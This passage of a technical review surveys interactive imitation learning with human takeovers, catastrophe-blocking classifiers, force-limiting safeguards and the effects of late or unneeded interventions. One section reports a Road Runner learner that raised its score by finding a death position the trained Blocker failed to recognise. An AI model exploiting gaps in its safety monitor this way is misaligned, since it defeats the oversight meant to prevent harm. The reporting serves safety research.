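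This kind of caution has a further drawback in interactive imitation learning, because the learner most needs corrections in unfamiliar states. A rule that keeps it out of all of them will produce data much like ordinary demonstrations. In the pendulum experiment, the doubt rule avoided this by letting the learner move the pendulum to the edge of the familiar states before the expert took over. The range of familiar states was then slightly larger for the next policy.

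One alternative is to estimate risk separately from novelty. Hoque and colleagues train a second network to predict whether the robot will complete its task from the current state, and call the supervisor if either the novelty or the predicted risk of failure is too high. This can catch bottlenecks where the robot is likely to fail even though the state is familiar. But the network predicts failure at the task rather than harm, so dropping a cable harmlessly and hitting somebody both count as failures.

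The risk threshold also depends on how often the supervisor is willing to help. If the supervisor agrees to help in 1% of states, the threshold is set so that 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed it. If 5% of those states are dangerous, most of the dangerous ones won't trigger a call unless they are also novel. This is a sensible way to ration the supervisor's time, but it doesn't limit the number of accidents.

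Nakamura (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, tries to estimate danger more directly. The method learns a world model, a network that predicts how the robot's actions will change its camera view. It then looks for states from which every available action leads to a visible failure, such as spilling the contents of a bag, and overrides the policy to keep the robot out of them. Danger is the right thing to estimate, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the world model predicts events it may rarely have seen.

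How a system combines its warning signs also matters. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and Worbis, 2025) raises an alarm only when the observation is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain. Requiring both should reduce false alarms over harmless novelties such as the meadow, but a confident mistake in the narrow gap would set off neither signal. EnsembleDAgger is more cautious because it stops the learner if it fails either test. Its discrepancy rule could catch that mistake as long as the expert is giving the right command.

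### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether a person could prevent every catastrophe during training and then teach a program to take over that job. Their learners used reinforcement learning, so they learned by trial and error from game scores rather than from a person's corrections. The person's job was much like the forest pilot's in an emergency.

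The experiment had three stages:

1. A human watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. When the learner was about to do something catastrophic, the human blocked the action, a safe one replaced it, and the learner received a penalty.
2. The computer trained a neural network, called the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions about what to block.
3. The Blocker replaced the human, and the learner trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

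Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so Saunders and colleagues had to choose what would count as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting one's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. A last-moment change of action could prevent all of these, so the two researchers who watched needed no skill at the games.

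Learners without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human and then the Blocker overseeing them, learners caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker even stopped a learner that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because a player who dies at the right moment can repeat the first level and collect more points. The learner could therefore score more by finding deaths that the Blocker didn't recognise. After 16 million frames, it found one by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. This position probably looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data.

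The researchers then checked the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight. Over 16 million frames, that would still mean about 1,600 deaths.

A learner that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but whose actions nobody blocked, never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the network gradually forgot to avoid the forbidden zone and had to enter it again to relearn. Even the protected learner still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers froze its learning and removed the randomness from its choices, so the Blocker had to stay on throughout learning.

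### Why the human labour grows

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophe examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

The low value of ρ kept the cost down. The untrained learner attempted catastrophes constantly, so examples were easy to collect. Once it had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that good from the start, the same 120 examples would have taken

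0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds,

or about 110 days without a break. At eight hours a day, that is 333 working days spent teaching a program to keep a paddle away from the bottom of a screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a learner may need 100 million frames just to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year of watching.

This is a particular problem for imitation learning. A learner that starts from good demonstrations has few accidents at first, so a person collecting examples of near-accidents will wait a long time for each one. Saunders and colleagues suggest seeking out catastrophes early, for example in simulation, and calling the human only when the learner is near a dangerous or new region. The second suggestion requires a detector that never misses a new kind of danger, and such a detector would face the problems with familiarity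 described above.

Their approach also needs the task to be slow enough for a person to intervene. They could give the person more time in Pong by slowing the game down, which isn't possible when a real robot is falling.

### Safeguards and damage on real robots

Newer experiments with real robots often limit the force a robot can apply when it makes a mistake, instead of trying to predict the mistake. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy chooses a target position ten times a second. For most tasks, a simpler controller adjusts the arm's movement 1,000 times a second and limits the force of contact. If the policy chooses a target inside the table, the arm presses on the table with limited force. The controller responds far faster than a person could. Human operators intervened less as training went on, and eventually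 not at all.

*SHaRe-RL* (2025) changes the force limit during the movement. The limit is high while the arm moves freely and falls as soon as the sensor detects contact:

F_limit = α(F_measured) × F_max,

where α is 1 when there is no contact and decreases as the measured force rises. For example, let F_max be 50 newtons and α = 1/(1 + F/10), both invented. An arm that keeps pushing against a rigid part as hard as the limit allows will settle at about 18 newtons. The rule doesn't need to know whether the state is familiar. It protects only against excessive force, though, and would not prevent an arm from gently knocking a glass off a table.

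A person can recognise dangers that such a rule can't detect. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) describes a plug that looked fully inserted in the robot's camera image, although the operator could see that it wasn't. If the robot gets into a dangerous position that the operator can't correct, the operator declares a failure and resets it. One stated purpose of the reset is to stop the policy from learning from hazardous states. DAgger would have an expert label those states, so the reset protects the robot but loses some of the data that interactive learning is meant to collect.

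The risk doesn't always fall steadily as training goes on. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) trained a real vehicle with human takeovers, which were frequent during the first 10,000 steps. They became frequent again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle completed its route alone. A supervisor who had relaxed after the early training went well would have been unprepared for the second peak, when more people nearby could have been hurt.

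Shorter training also reduces the time people are exposed to danger. Peng and colleagues trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch within 15 minutes each, with a person ready to take over. At five decisions a second, 15 minutes allows at most 4,500 decisions. One of the tasks was to stop for people who suddenly stepped in front of the robot, so at first those people relied on the supervisor to react in time.

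Having an operator present doesn't prevent all damage. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) studied robots controlled by an AI agent that writes its own programs, a method that differs from imitation learning but has similar physical risks. One robot swung its base into a cabinet while turning, and another drove its elbow into a camera. In a third accident, an overloaded wrist stopped the robot as it lifted a bucket from a squat, and the operator had to tell the agent to stand up first. In *The Open Ant* (2026), a walking robot gradually wore holes in its feet during reinforcement learning, though no single step was dangerous enough to justify a takeover.

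An automatic backup controller can fail too. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots with a controller that took over whenever the robot left a safe region around its normal standing posture. The region started small and grew during training. This reduced falls by a factor of 21 to 255, depending on the robot, compared with a standard learning method. But on the four-legged Ant, 8.7% of the controller's interventions ended in a fall. The learner therefore copied the controller's actions only from successful recoveries, a precaution that would also make sense with human takeovers.

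Training with a safeguard doesn't remove the need for it afterwards. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that when a filter corrects unsafe actions during training, any guarantee applies to the policy and the filter together. The policy alone may still choose an unsafe action, because the robot has never experienced the consequences. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore assume that their backup controller stays on after training.

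## Letting the supervisor take over

A supervisor who can take the controls can prevent many accidents and see how the robot responds to each correction. Kelly and colleagues designed HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) to give supervisors this control. They expected a driver in full control to provide better labels than DAgger's, though fewer of them, because the driver takes over only some of the time.

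### How HG-DAgger works

For a car, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The driver gives demonstrations, and the computer trains a first policy on them by behavioural cloning.
2. The learner drives while the driver watches.
3. When the situation looks unsafe, the driver takes the wheel.
4. The driver steers back to safe, stable driving. The learner has no influence on the car during this time.
5. The driver hands control back, and the learner carries on.
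6. After a batch of drives, the computer adds the driver's actions during takeovers to the earlier data and trains a new policy on all of it.

Steps 2 to 6 then repeat. In symbols, the car's action in state x is

π(x) = g(x)π_H(x) + (1 − g(x))π_N(o),

where π_H(x) is the driver's action, π_N(o) is the learner's action given its observation o, and g(x) is 1 if the driver considers the state unsafe and 0 otherwise. In words, the car carries out the driver's action if the state looks unsafe and the learner's action if it doesn't. DAgger chooses between the same two actions by a coin toss at every step.

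The computer stores training pairs only while g(x) = 1. It discards data from the learner's own driving, except for the learner's doubt at each takeover, which it logs to set the threshold described earlier.

### The driving experiment

The car had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane, one-way road. The parked cars were about 30 metres apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy received the car's position, heading and speed, along with the distances to the lane edges and to the next parked car in each lane. It output a steering angle and a speed.

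Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 of the driver's actions. Five more rounds followed, each with 2,000 new labels except HG-DAgger's last, which had fewer because the learner made few mistakes for the driver to correct.

In a simulator, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, possibly because of the worsening labels discussed earlier.

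Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. The driver took control by turning a steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. The table shows how the final policies drove on five arrangements of obstacles.

| | Cloning | DAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Road departures | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference from human steering (lower is closer) | 0.117 | 0.106 | 0.083 |

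Kelly and colleagues warn that the car data are too few for firm statistics. The published rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each drove about one kilometre. If the HG-DAgger policy drove equally far without a collision, its true rate could still be as high as three per kilometre, so the test can't distinguish its collision rate from DAgger's. The difference between six road departures and none is harder to attribute to chance. Such a gap would have a probability of about 3% if the departures were independent, but they probably weren't on so few courses.

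The experiment compares the methods at equal numbers of labels, but HG-DAgger takes more human time per label because the driver labels only when in control, rather than at every step as in DAgger. If an HG-DAgger driver were in control a fifth of the time, 2,000 labels would take 10,000 steps of attention. HG-DAgger changes both how much control the driver has and which states get labels, so the results don't show which change helped.

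### What the recordings leave out

Like the forest pilot's takeovers, the driver's takeovers keep the most dangerous states out of the data. The data also show how to recover from trouble but not how to avoid it. Spencer and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a robot can go left or right at a junction. If it goes left, it reaches a bad place where the supervisor takes over and turns left. If it goes right, nobody needs to step in. The takeover data therefore contain only the left turn in the bad place. A policy that goes left both times has zero training error on these data, but it needs rescuing on every run.

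The example leaves out the initial demonstrations. HG-DAgger keeps these, and they would normally show the right turn at the junction. The problem should therefore be worst when there are few demonstrations or when recoveries outnumber them.

### Learning from when nobody steps in

Spencer and colleagues propose Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which also learns from the robot's driving between takeovers. They assume that a supervisor who doesn't step in considers the robot's behaviour good enough, and that the robot was already doing something wrong shortly before a takeover.

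The learner gives each action a in state s a score Q(s, a), where a higher score is worse, and picks the action with the lowest score. B is the highest score that still counts as good enough. Training adds up three kinds of penalty:

- For the learner's actions well before a takeover, the penalty is max(0, Q(s, a) − B), which pushes their scores below B.
- For the learner's last actions before a takeover, the penalty is max(0, B − Q(s, a)), which pushes their scores above B.
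- For the supervisor's actions, the penalty is the sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over every alternative a′, which pushes the supervisor's choice below all the others.

A constant, λ, sets the weight of the third penalty relative to the first two. HG-DAgger corresponds to using the third alone.

In an invented example, B is 0 and the car drifts towards a wall just before a takeover. If the drifting action has a score of −0.5, the penalty is 0.5, and training raises the score. During the takeover, the supervisor steers left, which scores 0.2, while going straight scores −0.1. The penalty is 0.3, so training lowers the score for left and raises the score for straight.

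Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn, starting with a very bad policy and one demonstration. They labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover, about 3 metres of driving, as bad. They chose 15 because the car plans 15 steps ahead, so a bad position usually results from a plan made about 15 steps earlier.

| | Human-controlled steps before collisions stopped | All steps before collisions stopped | Jerkiness of the final policy |
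|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger stopped colliding after half as much driving as EIL, and with 28% fewer steps from the supervisor. EIL steered more smoothly, with 38% less jerkiness. Spencer and colleagues attribute this difference to HG-DAgger's data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. The car trained by behavioral cloning steered most smoothly but never learned to avoid collisions.

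In simulation, EIL needed the least data of any method. But the simulated supervisor took over exactly when a score passed a fixed limit, which is what EIL assumes supervisors do. The human supervisor had also trained to step in consistently. When a programmed supervisor in a racing game gave very different scores to similar-looking states, EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Ordinary supervisors may well be inconsistent too. When they miss errors like those in the study by Wang and colleagues, EIL would record many of those errors as good enough.

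### Giving takeovers more weight

Other methods keep the simple training of behavioural cloning but change how much weight each part of the recording gets. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes one for robot arms. At 20 commands a second, DAgger would need 600 labels for each attempt at a 30-second task, so the researchers had operators take over from the robot instead. The operators watched a simulated arm in a web browser, held down a smartphone button to take over, and moved the phone to move the arm.

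The method, Intervention Weighted Regression, relies on such tasks having bottlenecks, like fitting a pod into a coffee machine, where only a precise series of movements works. Operators tend to take over as the robot approaches a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through, so the takeovers show which movements matter most.

HG-DAgger would train on these movements and discard the rest. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that the next policy may then behave quite differently on the way to the bottleneck and make new mistakes there. Their method therefore also trains on the robot's own actions, but draws half of every training batch from takeovers. If the data contain 9,000 of the robot's actions and 1,000 of the operator's, each operator action counts nine times as much as each robot action.

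The experiments compared methods on equal amounts of human-controlled data. One operator taught the arm to thread a rod through a ring, and three taught it to load the coffee machine. The table shows the success rates.

| Training data | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| 30 initial demonstrations | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Initial and further full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Demonstrations and takeovers (HG-DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
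| The same plus the robot's own actions, unweighted | 74.7% | Not tested |
| The same plus the robot's own actions, takeovers weighted | 87.3% | 87.5% |

On threading, takeovers alone were no better than ordinary demonstrations, and adding the robot's own actions without weights didn't help either. The improvement came from the weighting, which also worked on takeovers that operators had collected with HG-DAgger, reaching 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on coffee. HG-DAgger's lower scores therefore came mainly from how it used its data. All the figures are for each run's best saved policy, so they are probably all slightly too high.

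Mandlekar and colleagues also had an operator collect all the takeovers in one large round instead of three. Final success barely changed on the threading task but was about 7% lower on the coffee machine task. Retraining between rounds seems to matter more for tasks with more bottlenecks.

Drawing half of each batch from the robot's own actions has a drawback, because that half includes the mistakes that led to the takeovers. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, remove these mistakes in a system called Sirius. They divide the data into four classes and give each action the weight

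w = P*/P,

where P is the share of the data that its class makes up and P* is the share the class should have in training. The table applies their rules to an invented dataset.

| Class | Share of the data (P) | Share in training (P*) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Robot's ordinary actions | 55% | 20% | 0.36 |
| Robot's last 15 actions before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
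| Takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |

The cut-off of 15 actions matches the operator's average reaction time of about 2 seconds. Sirius ignores these actions, whereas EIL learns to avoid them.

Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. The tasks included fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods. Removing any of the weighting rules lowered success in simulation, and so did moving the takeover share above or below 50%. The real-robot results come from one training run per method and 32 test attempts, with a single operator for each task, so the 27% figure is uncertain.

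For one task, they also tried storing only 500 of more than 3,000 attempts, discarding those with the fewest takeovers first. The policy did at least as well as it did with all the data, and learned twice as fast. Attempts with many takeovers contain more corrections and more unusual situations, and either could explain this result.

### Takeovers in large robot models

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train it on many tasks, then refine it for a particular job, often with supervisor takeovers.

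*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures for a related kind of large model. After training on thousands of hours of demonstrations, the model could not fold a cardboard box. Another 10 hours of standardised demonstrations raised its performance to only 24%. It seemed to have learned the overall task but failed at the small adjustments, so the researchers switched to takeovers.

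Each round produced 1 to 1.5 hours of recordings. Operators were in control for about 30% of the first round and 15% of the second, a total of between 27 and 40 minutes, compared with 10 hours for the extra demonstrations. However, someone had to watch for the full 2 to 3 hours of both rounds. Allshire and colleagues describe the takeovers as crucial to good performance on this task.

The training mixture for each new round was 80% data from the previous round, 10% new takeovers and 10% the rest of the new recordings. This worked better than training on takeovers alone, partly because the robot was inside a white enclosure during the earlier demonstrations but not during the takeovers. If the new background appears only in corrections, the policy can learn to associate the two. Including the robot's own actions from the same sessions weakens this false association.

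There is no agreed proportion of takeovers to demonstrations. Li and colleagues trained on 70% takeovers and 30% demonstrations in their simulated tasks. *DeMaVLA* follows HG-DAgger and records only the takeovers. *RePO-VLA*, a 2026 paper on a model that learns from recoveries, tests towel folding with and without the failed part of each attempt and advises against treating that part as expert supervision.

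A few takeovers can be enough to adapt a large model's behavior. *FlowDAgger* (2026) reports tests on eight real tasks, with 5 to 20 corrected attempts per task and no changes to the large model itself. Average success rose from 48% to 77%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 65%. The largest gain was in packing a toolbox, from 13% to 80% after ten corrected attempts. With 30 test attempts per task, the result for any one task could easily be off by 10 points or more, but success rose on all eight.

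The robotics company Physical Intelligence combines takeovers with reinforcement learning. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, trained a second network to estimate how close the robot is to finishing its task. The system uses these estimates to mark each action as positive or negative, except that it always marks operators' corrections as positive. The model then learns to produce positive actions.

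Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but add that stepping in disrupts the task and that even experts' corrections vary in quality. In the experiment by Teegavarapu and colleagues, some takeovers left the robot further from success than before. If professional operators make even some of these mistakes, the model will learn from bad actions marked as good.

Each of the two training rounds for box assembly used 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them. The number of boxes finished per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting level after the second. It isn't clear how much the takeovers contributed, because both rounds mixed the two kinds of attempt. Folding T-shirts and shorts became 50% faster over two rounds without any takeovers. Amin and colleagues see takeovers mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot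 solutions it wouldn't find alone. They don't expect corrections to improve finer points such as speed.

Another approach is to trust only part of each correction. *BEE* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a person would correct a proposed movement and how consistent the correction would be in each direction. An operator fitting a plug might always correct its sideways position the same way but vary the speed of the push. The system would then hold the robot closely to the sideways correction and let reinforcement learning find the speed. The method averaged 91.2% across four tasks, while two other methods with the same amount of new data averaged 57.5% and 42.1%.

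### What the supervisor has to do

All these human-gated systems depend on a person who watches the robot and reacts in time. Kelly and colleagues say HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise and respond to danger. If a driver needed 2 seconds to react, like the operator of Sirius, a car at 5 metres per second would travel 10 metres before the takeover began, a third of the distance between the parked cars in the HG-DAgger experiment.

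Liu and colleagues measured workload as the share of steps the operator controlled, which fell as the policy improved. They acknowledge that this measure is crude, since the operator still had to watch constantly. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) cites repeated monitoring and correction as one reason the approach is expensive to extend to many tasks and places. The real-car experiment with HG-DAgger needed two people at once, one to correct the learner and a safety driver to watch the actual road.

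## Takeovers that come too late or are not needed

A takeover shows the learner how to act only from the moment the supervisor takes the controls. Suppose a car drifts off the road and the driver brakes just before it hits a tree. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) point out in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that the next policy can learn to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the road. If it doesn't, the car will keep drifting, and drivers will have to keep taking over, until one happens to step in earlier.

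With HG-DAgger, a late takeover leaves the seconds of drift before it unlabeled. Cloning the whole log is worse, because the model then learns to imitate the drift. For example, if a model is trained to predict the next six seconds of driving and the driver took over after four, its target is four seconds of drift followed by two seconds of correction.

Unneeded takeovers do a different kind of harm. If a nervous driver brakes when the car was about to pass a parked van safely, the next policy learns from that data to brake behind parked vans.

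### Why supervisors step in late

Zhu and colleagues give several causes of late takeovers. Supervisors get distracted, and some small errors become visible only after they have added up. As the policy improves, people may also trust it to recover from minor mistakes, which delays the takeover when it doesn't. In the researchers' own driving experiments, the supervisor sometimes saw the car slowly going wrong and may have waited to see if it would recover. In some cases, the supervisor took control too late to prevent a crash.

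Even an attentive driver needs time to act. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) analysed reports from companies testing self-driving cars in California. After the car announced a failure, test drivers at Google and Mercedes-Benz took about 0.83 seconds on average to assume control. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 11.5 metres in that time. The figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem, because the car alerted the driver. Under human gating the driver gets no alert, so 0.83 seconds is closer to a minimum. The operator of Sirius needed about 2 seconds.

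The evidence that trust causes delay is weak. Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times rose with the number of miles a company's cars had driven, and attributed this to growing trust. But the correlations were only 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so mileage accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Wang and colleagues found that people corrected the good robot 6% to 8% sooner than the poor one, and after it had strayed about a third less from the task, although neither robot was improving.

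### What late corrections teach

Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of delay using a simulated humanoid robot, with a program as the supervisor because the robot is too hard for people to control. They trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size, which differed in how much error the program allowed before taking over. The average reward was 4,165 with early takeovers, 3,714 with intermediate ones and 3,343 with late ones. Runs ended prematurely about three times as often with late takeovers as with early ones.

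The results with a human operator and a real robot are less clear. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator a headset that displayed the arm's next 1.5 seconds of planned motion in the workspace, so the operator could step in before a mistake happened. For comparison, the operator also corrected the robot without the headset, usually when something had gone wrong or was about to.

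Jiang and colleagues used these corrections for ordinary cloning, as in HG-DAgger, and for preference training. Preference training pairs each plan the operator rejected with what the robot did instead from the same position, and trains the policy to favour the latter. The table shows each method's average success rate over four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer.

| Corrections from five attempts | Cloning | Preference training |
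|---|---|---|
| Without preview | 37% | 31% |
| With preview | 40% | 54% |
| Two attempts with preview, three without | 52% | 12% |

Each figure comes from 100 test runs, so the three-point gain from earlier corrections under cloning could easily be chance. Cloning did best with a mixture, perhaps because a policy must learn both how to avoid errors and how to recover from them. Preference training benefited from earlier corrections on all four tasks but failed badly with the mixture, possibly because the two kinds of correction gave it conflicting preferences.

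Late corrections had a clearer effect on how the robot moved. Policies trained on late corrections made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong roughly ten times as often as policies trained on early ones. Jiang and colleagues counted these movements only in successful attempts, so a robot can learn to make them and still finish its task.

Delay can do much more damage when the learner receives no corrective actions. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a supervisor who could only press an emergency stop while a learner practised landing a spacecraft. RLIF, an earlier method that learns to avoid being stopped, landed successfully 62% of the time when the stops were prompt and 1% of the time when they came 32 steps late. With a long delay, RLIF penalises whatever the spacecraft was doing when the stop arrived, which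 may have nothing to do with the mistake.

RIFT, the method that Pronovost and colleagues propose, also penalises the learner for departing from its initial policy, which came from demonstrations. It succeeded about 99% of the time even with a delay of 64 steps. This works only if the initial policy contains useful information about the task. When the initial policy had learned only from the stop signal, RIFT hardly improved on that policy's success rate of nearly 50%. Training also took 2.5 million steps, so somebody would have to watch for about 69 hours at the forest drone's ten commands a second.

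### Asking supervisors how late they were

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) marks a short, fixed stretch before each takeover as bad. If takeover delays are long and variable, a short stretch may miss the original error, while a long one will include good driving. Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), instead tries to work out which actions in a long stretch led to the takeover.

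They assume that every action a in state s has a cost c*(s, a), which the supervisor can judge but the computer doesn't know. The supervisor takes over at time t when the total cost over the last w steps passes a threshold α:

c*(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c*(s_t, a_t) > α.

An attentive supervisor has a lower threshold for taking over than a distracted one. A sudden, serious error can immediately exceed even a high threshold.

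Given the thresholds, the computer can compare stretches of driving. Suppose stretch A ended in a takeover at a threshold of 3, so its cost was above 3. Stretch B came from a run with a threshold of 2 and caused no takeover, so its cost was at most 2, and A must have been worse. If B's threshold had been 4, its cost could have been anything up to 4, and the comparison would be inconclusive.

The computer learns its own cost function by predicting the results of such comparisons. If C_A and C_B are the learned costs of the two stretches, the predicted probability that A was worse is

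e^{C_A} / (e^{C_A} + e^{C_B}).

With C_A = 3 and C_B = 1, this is 88%. Over many comparisons, actions that are common before takeovers and rare elsewhere should end up with high costs. To keep the costs realistic, the computer also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions and learns to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise. Without this step, 99% of test runs on a simulated highway ended in a crash or another serious driving error.

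The final policy learns to copy the supervisor's actions where they exist and to keep the learned cost low everywhere. It can therefore learn to avoid the drift that led to a late takeover, even though nobody demonstrated the right steering before the takeover.

To obtain the thresholds, Zhu and colleagues asked supervisors to rate each takeover from 1 to 4:

- 1: the car had made a minor mistake.
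- 2: it had made a significant mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
- 3: its run would end unless somebody acted immediately.
- 4: it had already crashed, or the takeover could not save it.

Human supervisors provided the takeovers for three simulated driving tasks. In the table, a run failed if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| | LfDI | HG-DAgger | EIL |
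|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: distance driven (simulator units) | 928 | 510 | 130 |
| Highway: failed runs | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| Roundabout: completed | 72% | 61% | 61% |
| Roundabout: failed runs | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Left turn at a junction: completed | 51% | 52% | 48% |
| Left turn at a junction: failed runs | 40% | 45% | 44% |

The improvement is large on the highway task, which also had the most takeovers, at over 2,200. At the junction, the methods differ by about as much as each method's own results vary.

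Part of the highway result came from extra runs that nobody supervised, in which the computer gave every crash a rating of 4. Without these runs, LfDI's failure rate was 50%, still much lower than HG-DAgger's. Collecting unsupervised crashes is acceptable only in a simulator, however. Some of the delay was also artificial, because the experimenters asked supervisors to tolerate more error as training went on.

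The method depends on supervisors reporting their own delay reasonably well. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisors' ratings with the thresholds they had asked the supervisors to aim for, the highway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%. Not having to estimate the delay in seconds makes reporting easier, but supervisors must still admit when they reacted too late.

The humanoid experiment, which used a programmed supervisor, suggests that prompt takeovers are better than repairing the effects of late ones. With late takeovers, LfDI raised the average reward from HG-DAgger's 3,344 to 3,863. This recovered a little over 60% of the reward lost to delay, but plain HG-DAgger with early takeovers still did better.

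### Moving recorded corrections earlier

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used takeovers from real roads and did not question the drivers. Their data came from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai that automatically saved the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. After removing faulty recordings, they had 11,162 segments.

The car's driving model generates 32 possible paths for the next six seconds and selects one, updating its selection ten times a second. In training, the target is normally the path the car took. Ren and colleagues change some of these targets in three steps.

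1. They move the driver's correction earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, the path shifted by Δ seconds is p(s + Δ) − p(Δ). Subtracting p(Δ) makes the new path start at the car's present position. If the driver swerved three seconds from now, the five shifted paths swerve after between 2.5 and 0.5 seconds.
2. A second network, the scorer, ranks these paths against the recorded one and 128 others based on the model's own proposals. The scorer is necessary because a swerve that was safe two seconds later may hit a kerb if the car makes it now. It learns to prefer paths close to those recorded in normal driving and after takeovers. In the six seconds before a takeover, it also learns to score the recorded path below the average alternative.
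3. In those six seconds, the best-scoring path replaces the recorded one if it wins by a set margin. This changed about 34% of the targets. The rest, and all targets from normal driving, stayed the same.

Ren and colleagues then retrained the part of the model that plans the car's path. They tested it in difficult scenes from other takeover logs, reconstructed in enough detail to generate new camera images and laser scans as the simulated car moved. The table gives the success rates in 587 scenes.

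| | Deployed model | Direct imitation of the logs | Refined targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Unprotected left turn | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All scenes | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Direct imitation solved 26 more scenes than the deployed model, so even imperfect takeovers were useful. Refining the targets added another 37. Direct imitation did slightly worse than the deployed model in two categories, by five scenes in one and one scene in the other, which is weak evidence that late or needless takeovers did harm.

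With paths shifted by up to 1.5 seconds, the success rate was 75.9%. Adding paths shifted by 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.5%, though on a slightly different set of scenes. This may mean that many drivers acted at least two seconds too late, but the scorer also had more paths to choose from.

These results come from reconstructed scenes, and Ren and colleagues report no road test of the retrained model. The other vehicles in these scenes repeat their recorded movements whatever the test car does, so if it brakes earlier than the original car did, the vehicle behind it won't respond. Ren and colleagues describe checks only for collisions and invalid output, so the success rate may not reflect navigation errors, which prompted 36% of the original takeovers.

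### Takeovers that nobody needed

It is hard to know how many takeovers are unnecessary. Dixit and colleagues report that Google used a simulator to examine 69 takeovers by its test drivers and concluded that 13 of them had prevented a collision. The other 56 also mattered for safety, for example because the car had misread a traffic light. But Google reported only takeovers that it considered necessary for safety, which left out any that drivers made for comfort.

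Drivers may take over more readily when they have seen the car fail. Dixit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the monthly rate of takeovers requested by the car and the monthly rate of takeovers initiated by drivers. They attribute this to a loss of trust, but a month of difficult roads or bad weather would also raise both rates.

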